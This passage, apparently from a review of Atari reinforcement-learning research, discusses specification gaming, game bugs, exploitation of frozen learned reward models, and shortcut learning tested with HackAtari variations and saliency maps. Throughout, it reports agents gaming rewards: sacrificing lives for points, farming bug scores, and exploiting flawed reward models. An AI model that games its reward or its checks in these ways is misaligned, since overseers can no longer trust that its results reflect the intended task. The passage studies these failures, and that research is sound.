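- *Flaws in a learned reward.* The agent trains on a network's prediction of what deserves reward, and its training leads it to situations that the network overrates.

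### Fighting monkeys in Kangaroo

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who climbs to the top of the screen to reach her joey, while monkeys try to punch her and throw coconuts. She earns points for reaching the joey, collecting fruit and punching monkeys. *HackAtari* reports that trained agents fight the monkeys instead of saving the joey, which earns 4.5 times as many points as pursuing the goal in the manual.

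This looks like a choice of the better-paid activity, but the paper's other experiments suggest that the agents never had the choice. The researchers removed the monkeys and coconuts, which left nothing to fight and nothing to fear, and compared average scores:

| Player | Original game | No monkeys or coconuts |
|---|---|---|
| PPO trained on the original | 1,838 | 0 |
| PPO trained without monkeys or coconuts | not reported | 0 |
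| People who practised on the original | 2,344 | 12,200 |

The PPO agents trained for 10 million frames, or just under two days of play. Those trained in the safe game from the start also scored 0, so monkeys can't have kept them from the joey. They probably never got that far. When the kangaroo started on a randomly chosen floor, so that some games began close to the joey, agents did learn to reach it. The first room of Montezuma's Revenge poses a similar problem, because an agent playing at random rarely finds the key.

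The human scores also cast doubt on the idea that fighting earns the most points. People averaged 12,200 with no monkeys to punch, more than six times what the PPO agents earned by fighting. The comparison isn't fair, because climbing is much easier without coconuts, but a skilled player might well earn more from the joey than from the monkeys even in the original game. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a post that introduces a well-known catalogue of such cases, reserves the term "specification gaming" for clear hacks and excludes solutions that are merely suboptimal. Kangaroo is a doubtful example by that standard, because fighting may just be a suboptimal way to score.

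### Spending lives to earn points

In a clearer case from the catalogue, a Road Runner agent learned to lose a life at the end of the first level so that it could replay this easy level instead of facing the harder second one. The ALE's reward contains no penalty for losing a life, so the agent benefits whenever it scores more by repeating the first level than by struggling through the second. A better player might score more by moving on.

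*First return, then explore* reports a similar trade in Montezuma's Revenge, where one version of Go-Explore learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance more quickly. The researchers then ended each of its games at the first death, both to prevent this and because a bug in the ALE's version of the game stops a player on the last life from advancing to the next level.

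The most elaborate example comes from Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours while being chased by enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents with an evolution strategy, which doesn't estimate values. It makes 798 randomly altered copies of a network, plays one game with each, and averages the 50 best copies, giving more weight to those with higher scores. It then repeats these steps from the average. The method selects only for the total score over all lives, without discounting or clipping.

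One of the resulting agents collected some points and then stopped working on the level. Instead, it waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed and died too. The agent lost a life, but the kill earned enough points for an extra one, so it could repeat the cycle over and over without breaking the game's rules.

### Bugs worth up to a million points

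The same method found a bug in Q*bert. After completing the first level, the agent jumped from cube to cube, apparently at random. The game did not advance to the second level. Instead, the cubes began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million before time ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why this happened.

The paper's three main training runs in Q*bert ended with averages of 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points over 30 test games each. Only the first average is high enough for the bug to have contributed to it. That run's network triggered the bug in 8 of its 30 games, although the games differed only in a short random wait at the start. If the other 22 games brought in about 10,000 points each, the eight must have averaged about 960,000. The published average is therefore not typical of games with the bug or without it. The paper doesn't link the enemy-baiting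 strategy to a particular score.

Other researchers have removed such points from their results, especially in Montezuma's Revenge:

- Ecoffet and colleagues found that the best recording used a bug called the "treasure room curse" in 51 of the 57 Go-Explore searches that finished the first level. They filtered out these recordings before training their networks.
- *Expert-augmented actor-critic for ViZDoom and Montezumas Revenge* (2018) reports agents that reached up to 804,900 points through a bug nobody had described before. The researchers left those games out of their average.
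- Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, discard any test game with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points, because an agent can stay in a treasure room and collect these indefinitely.

Excluding points gained by cheating is a reasonable policy, but it means that some published scores depend on what the researchers recognised as cheating. Two teams with equally good agents could report very different averages because one counted the points from a bug and the other did not.

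Mhammedi and Cohan also found a new bug. In the middle room of each level, Joe can jump from a rope towards the platform where a skull rolls back and forth. If he touches the platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and gives a reward, much as it does at a door. He can then fetch another key and do it again.

### Is the reappearing key a bug?

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the key in the first room reappears after a while, so the player can fetch another. Salimans and Chen learned this from their agent, as they describe in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*. They had recorded one game worth 71,500 points and trained the agent to play from moments near the end of the recording, then from progressively earlier ones. Go-Explore later used the same method with its own recordings. The agent finished with 74,500 points, gaining the extra points from diamonds that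 the demonstration had missed. Partway through the game, a key reappeared, and the agent used it to take a different route from the demonstration.

The description of their published code, *atari reset*, called this a flaw in the emulator, the software that imitates the console, but their paper called it a feature of the game. Mhammedi and Cohan agree with the paper and have a good argument, because some levels require the first room's key more than once. Some of their own best agents walk back and forth between the first room and its neighbour until the key returns, which can be faster than fetching keys from distant rooms. A designer who made the key reappear probably expected players to wait for it, so the behaviour doesn't seem to be an exploit, even though it surprised the researchers.

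The score of 74,500 that Salimans and Chen obtained doesn't show that their agent had learned a general fact about keys. The agent reached that score with very little randomness in its moves. With sticky actions, it averaged only 10,000 points, so it depended heavily on staying close to a familiar route.

### When the reward itself is learned

Many tasks have no score, so a designer has to convey the goal in some other way. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents with a *reward model*, a network that learns from someone's judgements what to reward. They withheld the game's score from the agent and even blacked it out on the screen, then used it to check the results. The training had four steps:

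1. The agent learned to imitate between three and nine games played by an expert.
2. It then played by itself. An annotator compared pairs of clips from its play, each 1.7 seconds long, and picked the better one.
3. The reward model learned to assign a reward to each moment, so that the preferred clips received higher totals.
4. The agent trained on these predicted rewards for 100,000 steps. Then the annotator judged new clips, the model learned from them, and the cycle repeated 500 times.

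If the model's predicted rewards add up to *R*<sub>1</sub> for one clip and *R*<sub>2</sub> for the other, the model takes the probability that the annotator prefers the first to be

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Totals of 2 and 1, for example, give 73 percent. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities fit the judgements.

The nine games were Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Pong, Private Eye, Q*bert and Seaquest. In most experiments the annotator was a program that preferred the clip with more points, but in some runs human contractors judged the clips.

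To test the finished reward models, Ibarz and colleagues took a model from a successful run, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose models kept learning, although a finished model ought to make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training continued in these three games, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the true score collapsed. The paper shows the collapse in charts but doesn't list the final scores. Agents whose models kept learning averaged about 35,000 points in Hero, 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye.

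The judgements almost certainly came from the program, because the frozen models came from the best of several runs and training with human judgements had only one run per setting. Human error is therefore an unlikely cause. A more likely one is that the judgements covered so little of the agent's experience. A full set of 6,800 comparisons includes less than 1 percent of it, and a preference between two clips doesn't show exactly which moment earned the points. If a model gives reward when Joe is near a key instead of when he takes it, an agent could collect reward forever by staying beside the key. OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* warns that a learned reward could have such "unnatural" regions of high reward.

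When the reward model kept learning, the annotator saw the exploits in new clips and marked them down. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models. But updating the model didn't make it accurate in every game. In Seaquest, agents averaged about 500 points with the learned reward and 12,400 with the real one. The agents trained on the learned reward never learned to surface. The researchers had hidden the end of each game from the agent and replaced it with a small penalty. An agent that stayed down gained more from the extra shooting time than it lost through the penalty.

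Human judgements also caused problems. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator marked down clips in which the player's character died, and the agent became passive, although the game's score doesn't penalise dying. In Pong and Breakout, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so missing the ball was sometimes worthwhile for the agent because the restart offered an easy hit.

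### Did these agents misunderstand the game?

Blüml and colleagues argue that agents trained on Atari games consistently learn "misaligned" policies, which pick the right actions for the wrong reasons. One of their examples is a Pong agent that follows the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. One could easily extend this criticism to all the agents in this section and say that they missed the point of the game.

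But these agents' task is to collect reward, and nobody specified that a joey matters more than a monkey. An agent that gets a million points from a bug has done this task better than one that completes level after level as the designer intended. A person competing for a high score might use the same bug, and we wouldn't conclude that she had misunderstood Q*bert. On this view, the people who chose the score as a measure of good play made the mistake.

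This reply seems correct for the bugs and the frozen reward models, because better learning would not have helped. An agent that learned to score higher in Q*bert would have triggered the bug in all 30 games instead of eight. An agent better at maximising a flawed reward model would probably have played the real game even worse. The reply also applies to the suffocating submarines in the experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, because the reward made staying under water worthwhile.

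The reply works only if the odd behaviour earns more than the agent's alternatives, and in Kangaroo it may not. With the monkeys gone, the agent had nothing to gain by staying where it was, yet it still scored 0. It had not learned that reaching the joey earns points, so its knowledge was incomplete even by the standard of the score. Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe another such gap in Alien. Their agent picked up an item that makes the player invincible, then went to where enemies appear to collect points for killing them. The plan was good, but the agent couldn't detect when the invincibility ended, which is a failure of learning even under the game's existing scoring.

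Most agents train on clipped and discounted rewards rather than the game's actual score, though the evolution strategy used the real total. If the Kangaroo agents' rewards were clipped, as is usual, saving the joey earned them no more reward than any other single event that scored points. In that case, the unintended play came partly from the training settings and not only from the game's scoring.

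Even if the reply is right that an agent did not misunderstand its task, the agent may still not understand the game. A person who uses a bug usually knows it is a bug, but the Q*bert agent had no need to distinguish the points for finishing the level from the points from the blinking cubes, because it received both in the same form.

### Rewards built from objects on the screen

If the measure is flawed, researchers can change it. *HackAtari* lets them define a new reward using the positions of objects, which it reads from the game's memory. In Kangaroo, for example, the agent can earn reward for getting closer to the joey, and in Pong it can lose reward when its paddle is far from the ball. Both rules come from *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the paper in which the skier learned to stop between the flags.

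*HackAtari* also used a large language model to write a reward for Seaquest that encourages rescuing divers, and PPO agents learned from it. The paper says that the original game rewards only shooting, but the game also gives points for divers once the player delivers six. The new reward may therefore help partly by rewarding divers sooner than the original game does.

An agent can still exploit an object-based reward. If the kangaroo earned a point for each step towards the joey and lost nothing for stepping back, she could collect points forever by going up and down the same ladder. Subtracting a point for each step back removes the net gain. To find out whether a new reward has worked, researchers need to check something that the agent wasn't trained on, such as how often the kangaroo reaches the joey.

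Mhammedi and Cohan made a narrower repair in Montezuma's Revenge, keeping the game's score but cancelling the points from the bug in the middle room. Whenever a reward arrived, their program compared a small patch of the screen with stored pictures of that room, then checked the last four frames for a jump off the rope. If it detected both the room and the jump, it treated the attempt as a death, and the search continued from a different position. The check works only for this bug, and they could write it only because they had already seen their program exploit it.

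## What happens when a familiar game is changed slightly?

An agent can play as the designer intended but choose its moves for the wrong reason, and its score will not show this as long as the moves are right. To detect this, researchers train an agent on the original game, change one thing, and test the agent without further training. The best-known result comes from Pong.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

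In Pong, the agent slides a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the game controls a second paddle on the other side. That paddle follows the ball's height even while the ball is moving away from it. An agent can therefore get the ball's height from the ball or from the opponent's paddle. The paddle is easier to detect, because it is about 16 pixels tall while the ball covers only a pixel or two in the shrunken picture that DQN receives.

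Researchers call a cue like this a *shortcut*. It predicts the right action in training but isn't what makes that action right. The agent has to be where the ball arrives, regardless of where the opponent is.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Delfosse and colleagues showed that agents trained on Pong relied on the opponent's paddle. The agents failed to catch the ball when the researchers hid that paddle or, in a separate test, froze it each time it had returned the ball.

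Suppose the opponent hits the ball 60 pixels from the top of the screen, and the ball travels diagonally to reach the agent's side at 120 pixels. In the original game, the opponent's paddle is also close to 120 by then, so an agent that copies its height returns the ball. If the opponent freezes after hitting the ball, its paddle is still at 60, and an agent that copies it misses by almost four paddle lengths.

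In *HackAtari*, PPO agents won the original game by an average of 16 points, or roughly 21 to 5, but lost to the frozen opponent by 12.6, or roughly 21 to 8. They still returned some balls, since random play lost by 20.1. PPO agents trained against the frozen opponent from the start won by 18.1, so the network can learn the game without the shortcut.

Freezing the opponent is a better test than hiding it. Hiding removes an object that was on the screen throughout training, so an agent might fail just because the picture looks unfamiliar. Freezing keeps the ball and both paddles looking the same and breaks only the link between the opponent's vertical position and the ball's.

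But the score shows only that the agent missed. An agent that copies the opponent should move to the height of the frozen paddle, while an agent merely confused by the change should miss in no particular direction. Recording the agent's paddle position each time the ball arrives would show which happens.

### Changing a game by editing its memory

The makers of these games never published the source code, so researchers change the games through the console's 128 bytes of memory. The HackAtari software overwrites chosen memory cells while a game runs, and the game's own program then draws the altered scene.

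Finding the right cell takes some care. In Pong, cells 21 and 50 both hold the height of the opponent's paddle. Overwriting cell 50 has no effect, because the game replaces the value at the next step. Overwriting cell 21 moves the paddle. To freeze the opponent at the right times, the software does the following at every step:

1. It compares the ball's position with its position one step earlier.
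2. If the ball is moving towards the opponent, it leaves the paddle alone.
3. If the ball is moving towards the agent, it writes the height at which the opponent hit the ball into cell 21.

Other changes are simpler. In Freeway, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 makes every car black. Another group of cells controls how the cars move, and setting them all to the same value makes the cars travel at the same speed.

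Editing a game's memory leaves the rest of the game as it was, so any difference in an agent's score must come from the edit. But the edit may change more than the researcher wanted, because Atari games had so little memory that programmers often used one cell for several purposes.

### Earlier tests in Breakout, Amidar and other games

Researchers tested agents on altered games well before HackAtari. In 2017, Kansky and colleagues trained A3C on Breakout and then moved the paddle slightly closer to the bricks, or put an unbreakable wall in the middle of the screen. A3C played badly after both changes, though a person would barely notice the first. A program that learned rules about how objects affect one another, and used those rules to plan, still played well. However, that program received a ready-made description of the objects, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage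 came from the rules.

In 2018, Witty and colleagues rebuilt Amidar, a game in which the player colours in the lines of a grid while enemies patrol it. Their version let them start the game from any situation. A form of DQN often scored far lower when they removed one enemy, filled in one stretch of line in advance, or moved the player's starting point.

Witty and colleagues also sorted the altered situations by whether a player could reach them in the original game. An agent that fails in a reachable situation has a gap in its knowledge of that game, while an unreachable situation, such as a grid with an extra line, tests whether its knowledge extends to a different game.

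In 2018, Farebrother and colleagues tested DQN on variations that the games already contained. Many Atari cartridges have several modes, which a player selects with a switch on the console. Space Invaders, for example, has modes with moving shields and with invisible invaders. Because the original designers made these modes, the researchers could not tailor them to make agents fail. They trained DQN on the default modes of four games and tested it on other modes of the same games, where it usually did poorly.

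The researchers then continued training the network in the new mode. It learned faster than a network starting from scratch if its original training had used standard methods against overfitting, which keep a network from depending too heavily on details of its training examples. An agent can therefore fail at first in a new mode even though much of what its network has learned is useful there.

These tests share a weakness, because many of the changes made the game harder or simply different, and a person might have done worse too.

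### The 2025 study of simplified games

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by focusing on changes that make a game easier. They used 17 games and about 30 variations (the paper gives both 30 and 32), and also tested people on 15 of the games. For example, the cars in Freeway stand still in one variation, and the opponent in Pong freezes in another.

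The researchers tested DQN, three later agents based on it, PPO, IMPALA, and several agents that receive information about objects. Like PPO, IMPALA adjusts its policy directly. It collects experience from many copies of the game at once. The researchers trained PPO themselves, for 200 million frames with sticky actions, and ran each agent for 30 test games on each version of a game. None of the agents trained on the variations.

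The human players practised on the original game and then played both the original and a variation. The paper reports 128 participants in one place and 134 in another. For each person and version, the researchers took the interquartile mean of the scores, so that one unlucky game would have little effect. They then averaged these means across people.

To compare results between games, they measured how far each player's advantage over random play changed:

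$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}|}$$

Here *M* is the player's score and *R* is the score of random play, in the new and old versions of the game. A result of 0 means no change, and −100 percent means the player is now no better than random. In Pong, random play scores about −20 in both versions. The PPO agents' advantage over random play fell from about 36 points to 7.5, a change of −79 percent.

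People improved clearly in 13 of the 15 games, while IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10. Agents that received a list of objects and chose their moves with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, did better than IMPALA, losing less than 30 percent of their performance in nine games.

The study is good evidence that training on one version of a game does not give agents the flexibility that people have. The pattern holds across several learning methods and many games, and the agents trained on far more than the 10 million frames used in the original HackAtari experiments. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues presented the study at two workshops in 2025, and their project page lists it as a preprint.

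The number of failures is weaker evidence of how fragile agents are in general, because the researchers chose the variations and built at least one of them, the frozen opponent, around a shortcut they already knew about. A random selection of small changes might have caused fewer failures.

The measure can also hide a failure. In the earlier HackAtari experiments, people scored six times as many points in a version of Frostbite with motionless ice floes as in the original. An agent that scored the same in both versions would get a change of 0 and count as robust, even though it missed most of the points available in the easier version.

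### Crossing a road where the cars have stopped

In Freeway, the player moves a chicken across ten lanes of traffic. In one variation, the cars are visible but stopped where they can't hit the chicken, so the player only has to hold the joystick up to score as fast as the chicken can walk. According to the project page, agents trained on normal traffic fail at this variation.

Agents may fail to cross when cars are parked because they have learned to wait. Suppose an agent stops below a lane whenever a car is close on the left. In normal traffic this works well because the car passes within a second or so, the picture changes, and the agent moves on. If the car is parked, the agent receives the same four frames at every decision, so its value estimates stay the same and it keeps waiting.

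An agent stuck waiting in Freeway has few ways to get moving again. A game lasts about 2 minutes 16 seconds, or about 2,040 decisions. In the 2025 tests, one decision in 1,000 was random, which gives an agent like DQN about two random moves per game. Sticky actions don't help, because the previous action they repeat was also to wait. PPO is more likely to escape because it draws each action at random from a set of probabilities, so it will sometimes step forward unless the probability of waiting is close to 1.

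If this explanation is correct, the agent got less wrong than its score suggests. A chicken that stops forever at the third lane scores 0, even if the agent would have handled the other nine lanes perfectly. In moving traffic, the same mistake would delay the chicken by only a fraction of a second.

The test with stopped cars also leaves open what the agent had learned about cars. The agent may respond only to a car's position, which is a shortcut because position predicts danger only when cars move. Or it may use both position and speed, as it should, but produce a meaningless output for a speed of zero because it never saw one in training. A researcher could find out by slowing the traffic in stages. As the cars slow down, an agent that uses speed should step out earlier and more often, at least until the speed is too low for it to handle. An agent that uses only position should keep stopping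 at the same distance from each car.

### Does a drop in score reveal a wrong reason?

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. They argue that a simplified game requires no new skills, so a player who chose the right moves for the right reasons in the original should do at least as well in the simplified version. People do at least as well, but agents do worse.

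The argument works only if a game that is simpler for people is also simpler for a network, which may not be true. Training adjusts a network only on the pictures it is shown, so four identical frames of parked cars may be as unfamiliar to it as a new game. An agent could use the right information in the original game and still fail when that information takes a value it never saw in training. It would be like a thermometer that responds to temperature but works only between 0 and 40 degrees and gives nonsense at −20.

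This would be poor transfer rather than reliance on a shortcut, and the two problems need different fixes. If an agent copies the opponent's paddle in Pong, training against an opponent that sometimes freezes should help, because copying then loses points. An agent that has no shortcut but has seen too few situations needs more variety of every kind.

There are three replies to this objection:

- *The pixels are familiar.* *HackAtari* separates changes of colour from changes of gameplay, and points out that the latter introduce no new pixel values. This rules out the crudest kind of unfamiliarity. But a network responds to combinations of pixels, and the combinations are new.
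- *People had no training on the variations either.* This is true, and it supports the claim in the paper's title that agents are far from human intelligence. However, people already know that parked cars are harmless. The comparison shows that agents lack knowledge of this kind, which they could lack with or without a shortcut.
- *Agents that receive objects also lose performance.* Changes of colour and shape can't confuse an agent that never sees them, so something else must be wrong. This is the most persuasive of these replies, although such agents can still meet unfamiliar positions and speeds.

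The variations differ in how much they change the image on the screen and in whether they really make the game easier, so none of the replies settles the matter for all of them.

### Judging the variations one by one

The original HackAtari experiments include PPO agents trained on each variation as well as agents that were only tested on it. Agent scores are averages over three training runs, and human scores are averages over at least three people.

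| Variation | PPO, original game | PPO, variation | PPO trained on variation | People, original game | People, variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent freezes | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway, cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Freeway, cars all at one speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
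| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
| Frostbite, ice stands still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |
| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |

Pong provides the best evidence of a shortcut. The researchers suspected a specific cue, the change broke only that cue's link with the ball, and the agents failed as predicted. They lost their advantage over the human beginners, who were poor at both versions, but still scored about the same as them against the frozen opponent.

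The Freeway results are harder to interpret. The drop from 31.4 to 24.6 shows that colour affected the agents' choices, even though a car's colour has no bearing on whether it is dangerous. The agents may have learned a shortcut, associating certain shades with certain speeds, since each lane in the original has its own colour and speed. Or the new shade may have made the cars harder for the network to detect, which would be poor transfer. Giving each lane the colour of another lane would separate these explanations, because every shade would be familiar but paired with the wrong speed.

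In Ms. Pac-Man, the agents lost about four fifths of their score in a new maze. *HackAtari* concludes that they had followed a remembered pattern instead of learning to navigate. This seems right, because an agent that had learned to navigate should have kept more of its score. But the agents trained in a maze that never changed, where remembering a route was enough. The new maze is also no simpler than the old one, so this result belongs with the earlier tests of transfer, not with the argument from simplified games.

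Two of the other changes don't clearly make the game easier. Boxing with one arm is a handicap, and people did worse too. Removing the shields in Space Invaders gives the player a clear shot but takes away cover. People scored about the same with and without the shields, given how widely their scores varied.

In Donkey Kong, the player climbs to the top of a building while barrels roll towards her. Without barrels, people reached the top but the agents scored nothing. Agents that had trained without barrels also scored nothing, so the failure can't be due to an unfamiliar picture. The agents had never learned to reach the top, just as the agents in Kangaroo had never learned to reach the joey. This wasn't clear from their score of 3,480 in the original game, presumably because they could earn points from the barrels. Removing the barrels shows what the agents hadn't learned, but gives no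 evidence that they relied on a shortcut.

Frostbite provides little evidence for or against either explanation, because the agents had hardly learned the original game. They scored 313 points on it, compared with 4,916 for people, so they had little skill to transfer.

The human scores also need some caution. People scored 7.6 points more in Freeway when the cars were all one colour, a change that barely makes the game easier, if at all. Practice is a more likely cause, because they had played the original first. Practice may also explain some of their improvement in other games, but not all of it, because a little more practice wouldn't raise scores sixfold in Frostbite while hardly raising them in Pong. Having many more participants, as the 2025 study did, doesn't remove an effect of practice unless some of them play the variation first.

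### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

An *object-centric agent* receives or extracts a list of objects and their properties instead of raw pixels. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues tested several forms, using object information from OCAtari, software that labels objects in Atari games. Some agents received a simplified picture that showed only where objects were. Others received a list of numbers with each object's type, position and size in the last two frames.

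Recolouring the cars can't affect such an agent's choice, because a black car and a yellow car in the same place produce the same entry in the list. Stopping the cars can still affect it, because each car then has the same position in both frames.

Another advantage of decision trees is that a test such as whether the ball is more than 5 pixels above the paddle gives the same result whether the ball is 10 pixels above or 100. A neural network's output can change unexpectedly when a number falls outside the range it was trained on. This may be why the tree-based agents lost less performance than IMPALA did.

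An agent that receives a list of objects instead of pixels can still learn shortcuts. In Pong, the list includes both the ball and the opponent's paddle, and the agent can learn to follow either. If the agent is a decision tree, a person can read which one it follows. Delfosse and colleagues (2024) discovered the Pong shortcut by inspecting an agent of this kind, and they fixed it by removing the opponent from its input. With a network that takes in pixels, they would have had to guess the shortcut first and then design a test for it.

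The 2025 comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using objects as input, because the tree-based agents and IMPALA also differ in their learning methods and in how they choose actions. Some of the object-centric agents also trained for only 40 million frames, a fifth as many as PPO. An agent that scores low in the original game has fewer points to lose, and a percentage loss doesn't reflect this.

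### Positions relative to the player

A recent experiment changed only how the list describes positions. Most object-centric agents receive each object's position on the screen. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes learning needlessly hard. In Asterix, the player collects objects such as cauldrons from several rows of the screen. The player should make the same move in every row when a cauldron is 5 pixels to the right, but the screen positions differ, so the agent has to learn the move again for each row.

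Derstroff and colleagues instead described every object relative to an *anchor*, which in the Atari games was usually the player. If object *i* is at position $p_i$ and the anchor at $p_a$, the agent receives $p_i - p_a$, and it receives the difference in their velocities in the same way. Shifting the whole scene by any amount *d* changes nothing, because

$$(p_i + d) - (p_a + d) = p_i - p_a$$

The agents were trained on 13 games for 40 million frames, with five training runs each. A plain network and a transformer each learned from the objects' screen positions and from their relative positions. The transformer compares the objects with one another and can take them in any order. For comparison, a PPO agent learned from pixels. The table shows the interquartile means of the agents' human-normalised scores on the original games.

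| Input | Plain network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, screen positions | 62% | 54% |
| Objects, relative positions | 77% | 110% |

The pixel agent reached 69 percent, more than either network achieved with screen positions, so a clean list of objects did not help by itself. The results depended on how the list described the objects' positions. Nothing else changed within each column, so this is much stronger evidence than the comparison between decision trees and IMPALA.

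On the HackAtari variations, the transformer with relative positions lost 4 percent of its score, and the one with screen positions lost 30 percent. These losses look small next to IMPALA's, but the two studies measure them differently. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues compare a score with random play, while Derstroff and colleagues compare it with the lowest possible score:

$$\text{retained performance} = \frac{r_{\text{variation}} - r_{\text{min}}}{r_{\text{original}} - r_{\text{min}}}$$

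The size of a performance drop depends on the baseline used to measure it. PPO agents scored 90.9 in the original Boxing and 1.9 in the one-armed variation. The lowest possible score is −100, so they fell from 190.9 points above the minimum to 101.9, a loss of 47 percent. Random play scores about 0 in the original and −10.8 in the variation, and the agents' advantage over it shrank by about 86 percent.

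The comparison between the two transformers is fair because both are evaluated with the same measure. It shows that a better description of the scene can prevent many failures that might otherwise look like evidence of shortcuts. An agent that can't apply a move outside the part of the screen where it learned it may still have had a sound reason for the move.

However, the researchers built much of this robustness in. An agent that receives only relative positions can't respond differently when the whole scene shifts, so passing that test doesn't show that it learned anything about space. The researchers also chose the anchor, and in a separate game of tag they designed to test this choice, the benefit depended on picking an object that mattered for the agent's decisions.

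Relative positions do not remove the Pong shortcut either. The list still includes the opponent's paddle, now as a distance above or below the agent's own. An agent can copy the opponent by keeping that distance at zero, which is if anything easier to learn than before. Following the ball has become easier in the same way, so a low average loss over 13 games does not show whether a Pong agent follows the ball or the opponent's paddle.

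## Do saliency maps show what an agent bases its moves on?

Saliency maps are useful for deciding what to test, but they rarely show why an agent chose a move. Researchers have to suspect a shortcut before they can test for it by changing the game. Making a map to look for one requires only the trained network and some screens from ordinary play.

### Two ways to make a map

A *gradient map* shows the slope ∂*f*/∂*x<sub>i</sub>* for each pixel *x<sub>i</sub>*, which is how fast the output *f* would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. A computer can calculate all the slopes in one pass, so these maps are quick to make. They are often hard to read, because changing pixels in the direction of the slopes tends to produce pictures that the game would never draw.

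Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one patch of the screen at a time instead and measured how much the output changed. The altered screen is

$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M$$

Here *I* is the original screen, *A* is a blurred copy of it, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask *M* is highest at the centre of the patch and fades with distance. Five pixels away it has 61 percent of its central value, and ten pixels away 14 percent. The altered screen is therefore blurred around one point and sharp elsewhere. The patch's score is

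$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

where π<sub>*u*</sub> is the list of raw action scores that the network turns into probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues calculated *S* at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurred pictures for a screen of 80 by 80 pixels. They made a second map in the same way from the value estimate. Their agents used A3C, in which the value estimate guides training but plays no part in choosing moves afterwards.

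A high *S* doesn't always mean the patch matters for the move. Suppose the four actions in Breakout have raw scores of 2.0, 1.9, 0 and 0. If blurring one patch raises all four by 1, *S* is 2, but the probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the differences between scores. If blurring another patch raises just the second score by 0.2, *S* is only 0.02, yet the second action becomes the most likely. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a later method based on *specificity* and *relevance*, which is meant to mark only what affects the chosen action in particular.

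Blurring also misses empty space. A patch of plain background looks the same after blurring, so its score is zero even if the agent moves there because it contains no enemy.

### Untracked ghosts and an ignored ball

Greydanus and colleagues used their maps to look for the causes of bad play. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps of several partly trained agents marked the corridors Pac-Man had cleared of dots, but not Pac-Man or the ghosts. The researchers concluded that the agents located Pac-Man by the cleared corridors and couldn't avoid the ghosts because they didn't track them. They then noticed that the agent receives zero reward when a ghost catches it.

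This was a useful discovery, but the network may either have failed to detect the ghosts or have detected them without this affecting its action scores. The map looks the same in both cases because it shows only effects on the output.

The Pong agent that Greydanus and colleagues studied won over 95 percent of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. As the ball approached, the saliency map marked the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. The researchers inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploited a predictable opponent.

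Another possible reason the ball was missing from the map is that these agents have a memory, and the method blurs only the current frame. The agent could already have worked out the ball's path from earlier frames, so hiding the ball for one frame would have little effect. Testing the agent with sticky actions would help distinguish the two explanations.

### A test with planted hints

To check their method, Greydanus and colleagues created agents that relied on a cue they already knew. They added a row of *hint pixels* to the top of each frame to show an expert agent's most probable move, then trained a network to predict the expert's moves. They trained a control network the same way but with random hint pixels, so it had to use the game itself.

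After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell the agents with useful hints from the control agents by watching them play. But in all three games they tried, the saliency maps marked the hint pixels only for the agents with useful hints.

The researchers also showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout. Without maps, 11 correctly said the control agent had the more robust strategy, and 18 did with maps. The same students answered both times, so seeing the agents again may have contributed to the improvement.

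This is good evidence that a saliency map can reveal a strong cue in a part of the screen that should be irrelevant. But the test was easy because the hint pixels were separate from the game's objects and gave the answer directly. Most real shortcuts involve objects that a good player might also have reason to watch.

### The Breakout tunnel, from map to claim

Greydanus and colleagues trained an agent that, like DQN, tunnelled through one side of the wall in Breakout. In one game, the value map showed little activity before the tunnel was under way. Twenty frames later, the map marked the far left of the wall, and it kept doing so for the next 70 frames.

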